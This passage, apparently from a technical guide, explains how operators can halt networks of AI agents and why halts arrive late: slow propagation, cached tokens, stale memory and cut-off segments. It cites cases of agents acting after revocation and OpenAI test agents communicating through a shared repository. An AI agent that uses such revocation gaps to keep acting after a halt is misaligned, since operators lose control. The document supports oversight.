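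A tree would not help the example firm, since sending directly to 40 workers is slightly faster and needs no relays. It starts to help when the network has hundreds of agents.

Gossip requires more messages, about 200 for 40 agents. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010), the theoretical minimum is one message for each uninformed agent, in log₂ N rounds, rounded up. But to achieve this, every informed agent must contact a new one each round. This forms a tree again, so one failure can cut off every agent downstream. The extra messages in gossip make it robust because an agent can receive the signal by many routes.

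Estimates of gossip's speed need checking against the time each message takes. *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a proposal for software that connects agents, models the delay as ln N divided by the rate at which agents pass messages on. It concludes from this formula, not from a test, that a new blocking rule would reach 1,000 agents in milliseconds. For that to happen, each agent would have to pass the rule on hundreds or thousands of times a second, since ln 1,000 is about 7. The design also lets agents keep working under the old rule while the new one spreads.

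### Waiting for agents to check a flag

A shared flag is the slowest method in the table, but the operator does not need to know which agents are running. An agent missing from the firm's records still receives the halt signal if its program checks the flag.

Suppose the example firm's workers check for a halt every 60 seconds, when they refresh their settings. The average delay is 30 seconds, so at four orders a second, about 120 orders worth €60,000 go out after the halt. In the worst case, all 40 workers check at the same moment, the operator changes the flag just afterwards, and 240 orders worth €120,000 go out. If the firm spreads the checks evenly over the minute, the total stays close to 120 no matter when the operator acts, although the last worker still continues for nearly a minute.

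*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measured this kind of delay with a program that changes cloud systems on agents' behalf. The program checked for withdrawn permissions every 5 seconds. Withdrawals took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most, close to the 2.5 and 5 seconds the formula predicts.

More frequent checks shorten the delay but increase traffic. If 40 workers each check once a minute, they make 57,600 requests a day. Checking once a second raises that to about 3.5 million, nearly all of which return no change.

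### When a relay receives the signal but does not pass it on

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when one relay in a tree fails. Two relays each passed withdrawals of permission to four gateways. After withdrawing a permission, the researchers sent the gateways 225 requests, each of which would create a file or database record if allowed. They then blocked the second relay's route to its gateways and repeated the test. That relay confirmed receipt of the withdrawal and stored a copy, but its four gateways allowed all 112 requests assigned to them. When the researchers restored the route, the gateways refused every request.

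The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built sets of 16 computers. This was expected, because the researchers had cut off half the gateways and decided beforehand which requests each gateway would receive. The test shows how much one failed relay can let through, but not how often relays fail.

Liu and colleagues also ran the test with an AI agent that chose its own next steps. When every gateway had received the withdrawal, the agent made 31 further requests across 20 runs, and the gateways rejected them all. When the withdrawal had reached only the relays, the agent made 344 further requests in another 20 runs and changed files or records 145 times. The agent completed few of its assigned tasks, so the numbers might differ for a more capable one.

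In both tests, a control panel that counted the relay's confirmation as success would have reported a complete halt. An operator needs confirmation from every gateway, and even that may not be enough, because an action may have gone through before the gateway closed. Liu and colleagues compared several rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete withdrawal. A rule that accepted the relay's stored copy wrongly classed the other seven as complete. A rule that required confirmation from every gateway was wrong five times. Their own program, which also checked for unwanted effects during a set period, made no mistakes, but they had designed the cases to test it.

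A second channel can make up for a failed relay. Liu and colleagues modelled 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which could not receive the direct signal. When all the gateways relied on reading a log every 10 seconds, each allowed about 50 outdated requests on average and used about 6 messages. Combining a readable log with a direct signal and help from other gateways reduced the average to fewer than one outdated request per gateway, but raised the number of messages to about 8. With half the gateways cut off, the combined method still allowed fewer than two outdated requests per gateway, but it used 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

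The backup has to read the current state of the permission rather than the sender's list of undelivered messages, because the sender removes a message from that list once a relay confirms receipt. A gateway that checks the list after that will not find the message.

### A halt that waits behind other work

The formulas in the table assume that an agent reads the signal as soon as it arrives. If the operator puts the halt in the same queue as ordinary tasks, it also has to wait for everything ahead of it:

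waiting time = items ahead ÷ items handled per second

In the example network, 300 queued tasks handled at four a second delay the halt by 75 seconds, so the halt can prevent only the orders that come after those tasks. A task queue also normally gives each item to a single worker, so one halt message would stop one worker and leave 39 running.

A fault can make the wait longer. If the orchestrator adds six tasks a second while the workers handle four, the queue grows by 120 tasks a minute. Each minute that staff spend deciding whether to stop adds 30 seconds to the time the halt signal waits in the queue.

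The halt therefore needs its own channel, which each worker's program checks before it starts another task. A program that can do only one thing at a time may still finish a 5-second task before it reads the halt. A separate process that listens for the halt avoids this wait if it can interrupt the work. The channel should also have reserved network capacity, because a faulty agent flooding the network with messages could otherwise delay the signal meant to stop it.

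### Why the slowest recipient matters

Suppose each of the 40 workers independently has a 99 percent chance of receiving the signal within a second. The chance that all 40 receive it in time is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, so at least one worker is late in about a third of halts. With 1,000 workers, the chance that all receive it in time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten are late. To have a 99 percent chance of reaching all 40 workers within a second, the firm would need each worker to have about a 99.975 percent chance of receiving the signal in time. With 1,000 workers, each would need about a 99.999 percent chance.

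One late worker may do little damage. In an extra minute it places six orders, whereas all 40 workers would place 240. The total number of unwanted orders depends on the average delay, but the firm can't safely restart, or tell its supplier that no more orders will come, until the slowest worker has stopped. The longest delay also matters most when a single action, such as deleting a database, could be disastrous.

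In practice, delays are often not independent, because agents share relays, servers and network connections. Suppose instead that all the workers in a cloud region receive the signal together, and that each region has a 1 percent chance of being late. All the workers then receive the signal on time in about 98 percent of cases, but a delay in one region leaves 20 workers running. An average based on individual workers would not show this risk.

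The example firm could send a direct signal and keep the flag as a backup. If 1 percent of workers missed the direct signal and found the flag at their next check, together they would place about one unwanted order per halt. With the flag alone, the workers would place about 120. Some agents may be unable to receive either signal, so the firm has to decide beforehand what those agents should do.

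### Google Cloud's off switch, 12 June 2025

In June 2025, faulty data spread through Google Cloud in seconds, but Google took 40 minutes to switch off the code that could not handle it. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's limits. Every region runs its own copy of the program with its own database, but Google copies policy changes between the databases almost instantly. On 29 May Google added a new check to Service Control, along with a "red-button" to turn it off. As a precaution, Google installed the new code one region at a time, but this did not expose the fault because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none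 occurred during the installation.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the databases. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region and customers' requests failed.

| Time since the faulty policy | Event |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The policy reaches every region |
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
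| About 25 minutes | The off switch is ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | The off switch is in place everywhere, and smaller regions start to recover first |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public report |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The last region, us-central1, recovers |

Google had built the switch in advance, but after finding the cause it needed about 15 minutes to get the switch ready and up to 15 more to distribute it. The incident report does not explain either delay. Sending the switch by the same route as the policy might have delivered it in seconds, but would have spread any mistake in it just as quickly. Google instead plans to distribute changes to such data gradually, so that it has time to detect problems. A firm can likewise introduce new instructions and permissions for its agents gradually and reserve the fast route for the halt. The halt message should then be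 very simple, and the firm should test it often, because an error in it would reach every agent at once.

The us-central1 region recovered late because its many Service Control programs restarted together and overloaded the database they all read. The programs lacked randomised exponential backoff, which spreads requests out by making each program wait a random time after a failed request and doubling the range of possible waits after every failure. Google's engineers had to limit the number of programs restarting and send some traffic to other databases.

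A shared halt flag could fail in the same way if 1,000 agents lost contact with its server and all retried at once when it returned. Backoff, in which each agent waits longer after each failed attempt, would protect the server but lengthen the time between checks. An agent whose wait had grown to five minutes could detect a halt up to five minutes late, so the firm should set a maximum wait.

The outage also continued outside us-central1 after the off switch was in place. In a preliminary account, Google (2025) put the end of the main disruption in those other regions at 12:48, about two hours after it began and more than an hour after the switch was in place. Google also listed its service for managing permissions among those affected, and noted that servers customers were already renting kept running. An agent on one of those servers could therefore have kept working while its owner got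 errors trying to withdraw its permissions. Google does not mention such a case. Some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud also lost access to that monitoring. A firm that rents its servers needs a way to send a halt signal that does not depend on the provider's control systems.

The outage is good evidence that even a well-staffed company with a switch already built can take far longer to distribute it than the network needs to carry it. It is not evidence of how much harm a late halt causes, because the outage blocked legitimate requests and a halt is meant to block unwanted ones.

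### Checking before every action

If a gateway reads the current flag before it allows each action, a halt takes effect at the next action, regardless of how many agents are running. The check slightly delays every action, even when nobody needs a halt.

That delay depends on what else the gateway checks. Khan's SoundGate, which must approve every action with an effect outside the agent, added about 1 millisecond to each action and could approve about 12,000 a second. A program by the researchers He and Yu took 28.2 milliseconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 136.9 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud. Their program also verified a certificate, checked whether the system it was about to change had altered since approval, and issued a temporary credential, so those times cover much more than reading a flag.

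In the example network, an order takes 5 seconds to complete. Even the slowest of these checks would add less than 3 percent to that time, and would prevent about 120 unwanted orders in a typical halt compared with a 60-second flag. The firm should clearly accept this delay. But an agent that reads thousands of records one after another would slow to about 35 a second if each read had to wait 28 milliseconds. A firm could skip the check for such reads and require it only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

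*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agents' credentials, describes the extra network step as acceptable in most cases. It also discusses credentials that expire after about five minutes. These avoid a check on every action, but an agent can still act after a halt until its credential expires. The paper adds that if the operator can withdraw authority at any level of a chain of delegation, the delay grows with the length of the chain.

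Checking every request also adds traffic and another point of failure. In the model by Liu and colleagues, these checks took about 600 messages per gateway, a hundred times as many as reading a log every 10 seconds. When a fifth of the gateways could not reach the service holding current permissions, refusing requests that could not be checked blocked a fifth of legitimate requests.

A check on every action is also only as current as the information it uses. He and Yu's program checked every request against a local copy that it refreshed every 5 seconds, and that copy caused its average delay of 2.6 seconds. A buyer of such a product should therefore ask how old the gateway's information can be, as well as how often the gateway checks. The information may be much older if the gateway keeps using an old copy when a refresh fails.

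The operation-limited credentials that Parakhin proposes are a compromise, since the agent checks only when it has used up its allowance. In his simulation, at 100 operations per time step, checking every 23 steps let through 2,400 unauthorised operations, while checking every 50 operations let through 50. The 50-operation limit required a check for 2 percent of operations. A limit of 10 would let through fewer unauthorised operations but require a check for 10 percent.

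If each of the example firm's 40 workers checked for a halt after every five orders, together they could place up to 200 orders after a halt, little better than the 240 that a 60-second flag allows. But if a fault made the workers order ten times as fast, the flag would allow up to 2,400 orders, while checking after every five would still allow only 200. At their normal speed, the workers place so few orders that they could check for a halt at every one.

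## Cached settings, credentials and instructions that outlast the halt

In October 2011, ten months before its router failed, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data. According to the SEC, the firm had tested its disaster recovery over a weekend. When trading began on Monday morning, the desk was still using the test data to generate automatic quotes (offers to buy or sell at stated prices).

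Knight then limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. Stopping after a trade would limit the loss from almost any bad data. But none of these changes let the system detect stale data, and the SEC noted that Knight had no way to test whether its systems relied on it.

A cached parameter is a local copy of a setting, limit or permission that a program keeps using after the original has changed. If an operator changes a control that should stop an agent, but the agent reads only its cached copy, the agent keeps running under limits that no longer apply.

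### Why systems keep copies

Programs keep copies of their settings because looking up every setting before every action would be slower, and they would stop working whenever the settings server did. Changes therefore take time to appear. *Troubleshoot IAM*, a help page on the permission system of Amazon Web Services (AWS), attributes the delay partly to copying data between servers and regions, and partly to caches that keep an old value until it times out. AWS advises customers to verify that a change has spread before they rely on it. After a halt, an operator can check by sending a harmless request that the system should now refuse.

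Delays add up when one cached copy is refreshed from another. Suppose the example firm's gateway refreshes its settings every 60 seconds from a regional server, which refreshes its own copy every 5 minutes. If staff cut the purchasing budget to zero, the change takes 3 minutes on average to reach the gateway, and 720 more orders go out in that time. At worst it takes 6 minutes, and 1,440 orders go out. An engineer who looked only at the gateway's refresh time would expect no more than 240.

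### When a refresh fails

A program that cannot refresh its settings can either stop or carry on with the last known values. Carrying on spares customers an outage, but it also lets a faulty agent keep running after a halt signal is sent.

In December 2023, AWS was slow to apply new and changed permissions, but requests that relied on existing permissions still worked, according to company status notices reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). This suited customers whose websites depended on those permissions. But a customer who tried to stop an agent by removing its permissions might have had to wait while the agent continued to use them. The notices do not mention such a case.

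In the example network, suppose the settings server fails just before staff set the budget to zero, and stays down for 40 minutes. If the gateway keeps using its cached copy of the old budget, and that budget is large enough, the workers place 9,600 more orders worth €4.8 million. The firm can limit this to at most 1,200 orders by making the gateway refuse orders once its copy is 5 minutes old. But then every outage longer than 5 minutes stops purchasing, even when nobody wants a halt.

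A maximum age works only if the program measures age from the last time the settings server confirmed the value. A program that reloads its settings from disk after a restart may treat them as new even if they are hours old. The firm should also show operators the age of the oldest copy in use, which would have exposed Knight's test data.

### Tokens that a service accepts without asking

An access token is also a copy, because it records what its holder could do when the issuer created it. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the German security company ERNW, explains how this delays revocation. Some tokens are meaningless strings, so a service has to check with the issuer to find out what they permit. Others contain the permissions and expiry time, along with the issuer's signature. A service can verify that signature without contacting the issuer, so it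 can still accept a token that the issuer has withdrawn.

Microsoft Entra, an identity service many firms use to manage accounts, issues self-contained tokens. An administrator who disables an account can also revoke its refresh tokens, the longer-lasting credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The program then can't renew its access, but ERNW found that its current access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes. A widely used standard for revoking tokens would not solve this, because the revocation request goes only to the issuer.

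The example firm's workers use 15-minute tokens. If the firm issues them at even intervals, they have an average of 7.5 minutes left when the firm revokes them. As long as the orchestrator keeps the queue filled, the 40 workers place about 1,800 more orders, worth €900,000. They place three-quarters of these in the first 7.5 minutes, while most workers still have a valid token. If every worker had just renewed, they would place 3,600.

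### Revocation delays at three large providers

The table gives the delays that Microsoft documents for Entra, AWS in *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, and Google Cloud in *Access change propagation* and its guidance on compromised credentials. The last column shows how many orders the example network would place during each delay, assuming tokens expire at even intervals.

| Provider | Administrator's action | Time to take effect | Further orders |
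|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | Disable an account, where the service receives no alerts | When the token expires, one hour by default | 7,200 on average |
| Microsoft Entra | Disable an account, where the service receives alerts | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 3,600 |
| Microsoft Entra | Change an access policy or group | Up to a day | Up to 345,600 |
| AWS | Revoke all current sessions for a role | About 30 seconds | About 120 |
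| Google Cloud | Change an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or more | 480 to 1,680 or more |
| Google Cloud | Remove an account from a group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours | 14,400 an hour |
| Google Cloud | Delete the key that produced a service account's token | When the token expires, 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours | 7,200 on average by default |

How quickly an agent loses access can depend more on the action taken than on the provider. Removing an agent from a group is a narrow way to reduce its access, but it is among the slowest. According to Google Cloud, removing somebody from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them.

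Microsoft's alerts come from a system called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, for example, Entra notifies the services directly instead of waiting for them to check. ERNW timed four services and found that SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, which handles email, often took up to 5 minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW tested each combination of service and event only three times.

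Coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. Of 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported the alerts. A program must also request a token that responds to the alerts, and some of Microsoft's own programs did not. Coverage is narrower still for software that signs in under its own identity, as many agents do. For this software, the alerts apply only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's common entry point to services such as email and files, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. They do not cover managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud maintains for programs running on it. Where the alerts apply, an administrator can end an application's access early by marking the application as compromised, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes.

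AWS can block temporary credentials before they expire because it applies a role's current policy to credentials it has already issued, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. To revoke a role's sessions, AWS adds a rule that refuses any session started before a cut-off time. It sets the cut-off about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that start while the rule is spreading. Sessions that start after the cut-off work normally, so a faulty worker that can request a new session by itself may be working again within a minute. To prevent this, the firm also has to remove the worker's permission to start sessions.

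Google Cloud cannot revoke a service account's tokens, but an administrator can block them by disabling the account or adding a rule that denies it access. Google Cloud advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, because any unexpired token would start working again. An operator who ended a halt after 20 minutes could restore access to a faulty agent that had kept its old token.

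Google's older API keys, which programs use to call services such as Maps or the Gemini models, also keep working for a time after they are deleted, which the deletion screen does not mention. In May 2026, Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reported ten trials in which he deleted a key and kept sending requests with it. The key kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The deletion reached some servers sooner than others. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another.

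Even a 5 percent success rate gives little protection against a program that retries, because 14 independent attempts at that rate would give it a better than even chance of getting through. Google closed Leon's report without changing the system, and he advises assuming that a deletion takes 30 minutes. Google can revoke other credentials faster. Deleted service account keys stopped working in about 5 seconds, and the newer type of Gemini key in about a minute.

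### What short-lived web certificates show

Web browsers face a similar problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if somebody steals the site's private key. Browsers have often accepted certificates whose status they could not check, because refusing them would have blocked working websites whenever the issuer had a fault. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in steps, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days.

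Expiry is dependable because a credential expires even if no message arrives. The move to shorter lifetimes is practical for websites because software can renew certificates automatically, but it does not make revocation fast. With six-day credentials, the example firm's workers would place about a million orders, on average, before the credentials expired.

Microsoft experimented with shorter-lived access tokens and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk. A program may need a separate token for each service it uses and has to renew them all day, whereas a website renews one certificate every few weeks.

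### Cancelling everything derived from one credential

In the example network, the orchestrator could use its own token to give worker 17 a narrower one, and worker 17 could do the same for its two helpers. If the firm cancels the orchestrator's token, all the tokens derived from it should stop working too.

Cloud services do not always work this way. Deleting a Google service account's key leaves the tokens it produced valid. Many firms manage staff accounts in one system and use it to sign in to AWS. Disabling someone in that system does not end their open AWS sessions, according to the AWS Security Blog. AWS's *Revoke user access* warns that a disabled user with an open session in its access portal can keep taking on new roles until an administrator removes the user's access to them. Leon also cites an earlier finding that a deleted AWS key kept working for about 4 seconds, long enough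 that an agent could use it to create replacement credentials.

For a cancellation to reach the helpers, every service they use has to check three things about the chain of tokens:

- the holder of each token signed the one below it;
- no token grants more than the one above it, or lasts longer;
- nobody has cancelled any token in the chain.

The limit on how long each token lasts is easy to overlook. Suppose every token in the example lasts 15 minutes, regardless of when the token above it expires. If the orchestrator issued worker 17's token just before its own expired, and worker 17 did the same for a helper, the helper could act for almost 30 minutes after the orchestrator's authority had ended.

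Checking for revocation is the hardest part, because the service needs current information about every level of the chain. *VERA* notes that the usual systems for revoking certificates cancel a whole credential rather than a single delegation. It proposes signed evidence that lets services in different organisations check authority and revocation without consulting a central registry for each decision. That evidence is itself a copy, so each service still needs a limit on how old it can be.

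The issuer also has to record where each permission came from. If its records show only that worker 17 may place orders, it cannot tell whether that permission should end when the purchasing department withdraws a permission it granted. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites research showing that correct revocation can require this history as well as a record of who has access now. It also describes credentials that lapse unless the holder regularly proves that its parent is still active, which limits how long an agent can continue after its parent stops.

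Another approach avoids giving agents credentials that they could pass on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called MiniScope, in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes requests on the agent's behalf. The operator then only needs to stop the intermediary from serving that agent. The agent has no saved token to keep using, although it may still have other routes.

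### Registries and standards for agents' authority

A November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would record the chain of authority in a legal registry, where each agent's entry would name the person or company responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would require every copy of an agent to have a child entry under its creator's before it acts. The rules for copying would set how many copies an agent may make, where they may run, how much they may spend and how long their credentials last. A control attached to the agent would not pass on requests for any copy without an entry.

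The architecture also includes a "legal kill switch" that would end an agent's authority. An operator could use the registry's parent and child entries to find every registered copy descended from a faulty agent. But a halt would depend on other systems checking the registry and on how recent their information was. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the design stops someone from copying a freely available model onto hardware outside the scheme. The unregistered copy would get less from organisations that dealt only with registered agents. The paper lists a formal threat model and practical testing among the open questions, so there is no evidence yet of how quickly such a halt would work.

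Technical standards are also unfinished. Liu and colleagues cite five Internet-Drafts on agents' certificates, identity and delegated authority and on revoking tokens across systems. These drafts are working documents, not adopted standards. *VERA* compares several existing approaches and finds that none covers withdrawing a single delegation from an agent with several parents in different organisations. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard for API keys under which every leaked key would be disabled, or in the process of being disabled, within 60 seconds of its discovery. The example network would place 240 orders in that time, far fewer than during most of the delays in the table.

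### Instructions lost or kept in an agent's memory

An agent also works from copies of its instructions. The program that runs it sends the model a text, called the context, that contains the task, earlier messages and results from tools. When the context becomes too long, the program usually shortens it, often by asking a model for a summary. The summary can leave out a limit stated at the start, as happened with Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent. If each summary had a 90 percent chance of keeping a limit, the limit would have less than a 50 percent chance of surviving seven summaries.

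Information can also stay in an agent's context for too long. Staff at the example firm may correct the stock figure that the orchestrator misread, but the 300 queued tasks still list the wrong goods, and workers that have already read their tasks have the error in their contexts. If staff reopen the gateway at this point, the unwanted orders resume.

Some agents keep notes in files to continue a task in a later session. Suppose one writes, "Stock nearly gone, order without waiting for approval." The note survives a restart, a new access token and a change of model. A product that restores an agent to its earlier state, such as MuleSoft's, could also bring back the instruction that caused the trouble.

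Unlike a token, a note has no expiry time or issuer unless the program adds them. The firm's program could record who gave each instruction and when, and ignore notes past a certain age. After a halt, staff could block restarted agents from reading anything the agents wrote since the first sign of trouble, while keeping it for the investigation.

The program can also fetch the current limits and add them to every request to the model, so they do not depend on a summary. This makes each request slightly longer and more expensive, and the model may still follow an older instruction left in the context. Spending limits and permissions therefore belong in the gateway, where errors in an agent's memory cannot change them.

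### What each remedy costs

The next table compares ways to make the example firm's gateway refuse orders after a revocation. Its counts include only new orders that the gateway accepts and are based on an assumed delivery time of one second for pushed messages.

| Remedy | New orders after revocation | Routine traffic a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens | 1,800 on average | 3,840 renewals | Slow to stop |
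| One-minute tokens | 120 on average | 57,600 renewals | A short fault at the issuer stops every worker |
| A check on every order | None | 345,600 checks | Every order depends on the service that answers |
| A version number that the gateway reads every 5 seconds | 10 on average | 17,280 reads | Cancels every worker's token at once |
| A pushed message | 4 | None | If the message fails, tokens work until they expire |

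Halving the lifetime of a token halves the average number of unwanted orders and doubles the number of renewals. The extra traffic would be a small burden for this firm, but shorter lifetimes make it more dependent on the issuer. If workers renew their tokens only at expiry, a 5-minute failure of the issuer would cut off about a third of those with 15-minute tokens and all of those with one-minute tokens.

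The firm can put a version number on every token and cancel all the older ones by raising the required number. The gateway then needs to store only that number instead of a list of revoked tokens. AWS's cut-off time works in much the same way and is just as disruptive. AWS warns that everyone using the role loses access and may lose unsaved work. The firm could limit the disruption by using a separate number for each task or model version. GitHub, a platform for storing software, made a similar change in August 2026. According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), administrators can now revoke one type of credential, whereas the emergency control previously applied to all of a user's credentials.

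Version numbers also help with settings. If an old message raising the budget arrives after a newer one that sets it to zero, the gateway can ignore the old message because its version number is lower. Without version numbers, the late message would undo the halt.

Pushed messages are fast and create almost no routine traffic, but a firm that relies on them may make its tokens last longer. Microsoft allows tokens to last up to 28 hours when the program and service support its alerts, although ERNW found such lifetimes at only seven of the 33 services. If an alert misses one of the example firm's workers, that worker places an average of 45 more orders with a 15-minute token, compared with 5,040, worth about €2.5 million, with a 28-hour token.

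Even if its gateway checks every order, the example firm should use short-lived tokens for services its agents reach by other routes. Before giving an agent access to an outside service, the firm should ask how revocations reach that service and how long it takes to act on them.

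## Dividing the network, and stopping agents that lose contact

A firm can divide its network into segments to limit the harm a faulty agent does. Each segment has few connections to the rest of the network, and an operator can cut it off separately. This makes it harder for problems to spread and lets staff stop one segment while the others keep working. But a barrier that keeps faulty instructions out of a segment can also block the halt signal.

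### What a barrier contains and what it blocks

The misread stock figure would affect both of the example network's regions, because workers in both take tasks from the same orchestrator. Suppose the firm instead divides purchasing into four product groups, each with ten workers and its own orchestrator, queue, budget and supplier account. A misread figure would then affect only ten workers, which together place one unwanted order a second instead of four. Unwanted orders would add up to €30,000 a minute instead of €120,000, and the other 30 workers could keep working while those ten are halted.

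But the firm then has four sets of everything to maintain, and idle workers in one group cannot take on work from a busy one. A signal to halt all purchasing also has to reach four orchestrators and four queues.

Disconnecting a segment can block the halt signal while the agents inside keep working. Suppose staff distrust the workers in the second region and disconnect it from the rest of the firm's network. If the region has its own gateway and internet connection, its 20 workers can still reach the supplier, and they place two orders a second for as long as they have tasks. Nothing can spread from the region to the rest of the firm, but a halt signal can no longer get in. Staff should first close the region's route to the supplier and leave the control connection open until the workers have confirmed that they have stopped.

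### Where to draw the boundaries

Boundaries work best where they cut the routes that faults take, and those routes often have little to do with geography. For example, a shared repository connected OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents. To check a proposed boundary, a firm can list everything that agents on both sides can change, such as files, queues and databases. A fault could cross the boundary through any of these. Using the same model on both sides also weakens the boundary, because both sides would share the model's faults.

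If work has to cross a boundary between agents, the barrier must let it through, and faulty work can get through the same way. A boundary is therefore easier to defend between two groups of agents that exchange a file once a day than between an orchestrator and its workers.

The firm also has to consider what it might need to stop separately, such as purchases from one supplier or work for one client. If it has not divided the network that way before an emergency, it will have to stop a larger part of it.

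### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models, June 2026

Anthropic could bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only by withdrawing both models from everyone, because it had no way to sort users by nationality, as Perez explains. The government's order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls and that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

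Anthropic could separate Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from its other models, so the others stayed available. It had also divided the two models' users. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Neither division matched the order, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have either, since it would have missed foreigners in the United States and cut off Americans abroad.

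Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Anthropic says the recalled model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, far too many to check for citizenship in an evening. To comply more narrowly, the company would have needed to record and verify nationality when people signed up. That would have been expensive and intrusive, the order might never have come, and no firm can prepare for every possible order.

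A stop limited to the suspected danger might have been narrower still. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and later trained a filter to block that method. But the filter did not exist on 12 June, so users went without the models while Anthropic built it.

### Giving the halt a separate route

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers could not use their control tools because the tools depended on the network that had failed. According to the company (Facebook, 2021), during routine maintenance somebody issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. A program checked such commands for mistakes, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

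Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency connection. Many internal tools also failed because they relied on Facebook's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security delayed them further. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

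Facebook judged the added security worth a slower recovery because such an outage should be rare. That is reasonable for a website that has gone offline, since waiting does no further harm to outsiders. A slow recovery is harder to justify when staff are locked out of a network whose agents are still placing orders.

Facebook did not explain why the emergency connection failed. A second connection is of little use if it depends on the same cables, login service or address directory as the first. The example firm could give each region's gateway a mobile data connection for the halt signal, store the necessary addresses on the gateway, and give staff a login that works when the main one is down.

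If the new route could carry any message, agents might use it to communicate across segments, as OpenAI's agents did with the repository. The firm can prevent this by making the route accept only a few fixed commands from the control system and giving agents no access to it.

### Why the sender cannot always know

Even a well-designed separate route can fail, and the operator may then be unable to tell whether the signal arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this difficulty using the coordinated attack problem, also called the two generals problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

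General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that it arrived. B therefore sends a confirmation. B knows that A will not attack without this confirmation, so B will not attack until A confirms receiving it, and so on.

A short proof shows that no number of confirmations is enough:

1. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and choose the one that needs the fewest delivered messages.
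2. The general who sends the last message cannot know whether it arrives, so he must attack either way.
3. Because the plan guarantees that both attack together, the other general must also attack, even if he never receives that message.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest messages.

A plan with no messages fails too, because B would not know about the attack.

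Halting a worker is in one respect easier than coordinating an attack, because the worker can stop as soon as it receives the signal. If its reply gets through, the operator knows the signal arrived, but if no reply comes, the operator cannot tell whether the network lost the signal or only the reply. Resending the signal helps with occasional losses. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only one time in a thousand, but resending will not help if somebody has cut the cable.

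The two sides can still coordinate by using clocks. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of coordination that real systems can achieve, such as ensuring that everyone acts within a set period. The firm can program each worker in advance to stop if it receives no message for a set time. The worker will then stop even if a broken link blocks the halt signal.

### Heartbeats and leases

When an exchange stops receiving a trading firm's heartbeats, it cancels the firm's waiting orders. In a network of agents, a missing heartbeat has to stop the agent itself. A lease can do this by giving the agent permission to act that expires at a set time unless the agent renews it.

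In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files held on a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server will not let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the server cannot reach the computer, it waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change, so a lost connection can only delay the change.

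The example firm could use leases as follows:

1. A permission server grants each worker a 30-second lease.
2. Before starting an order, the worker's program checks that the lease is still valid.
3. Every 10 seconds, the program sends a heartbeat, and the server replies with a new 30-second lease.
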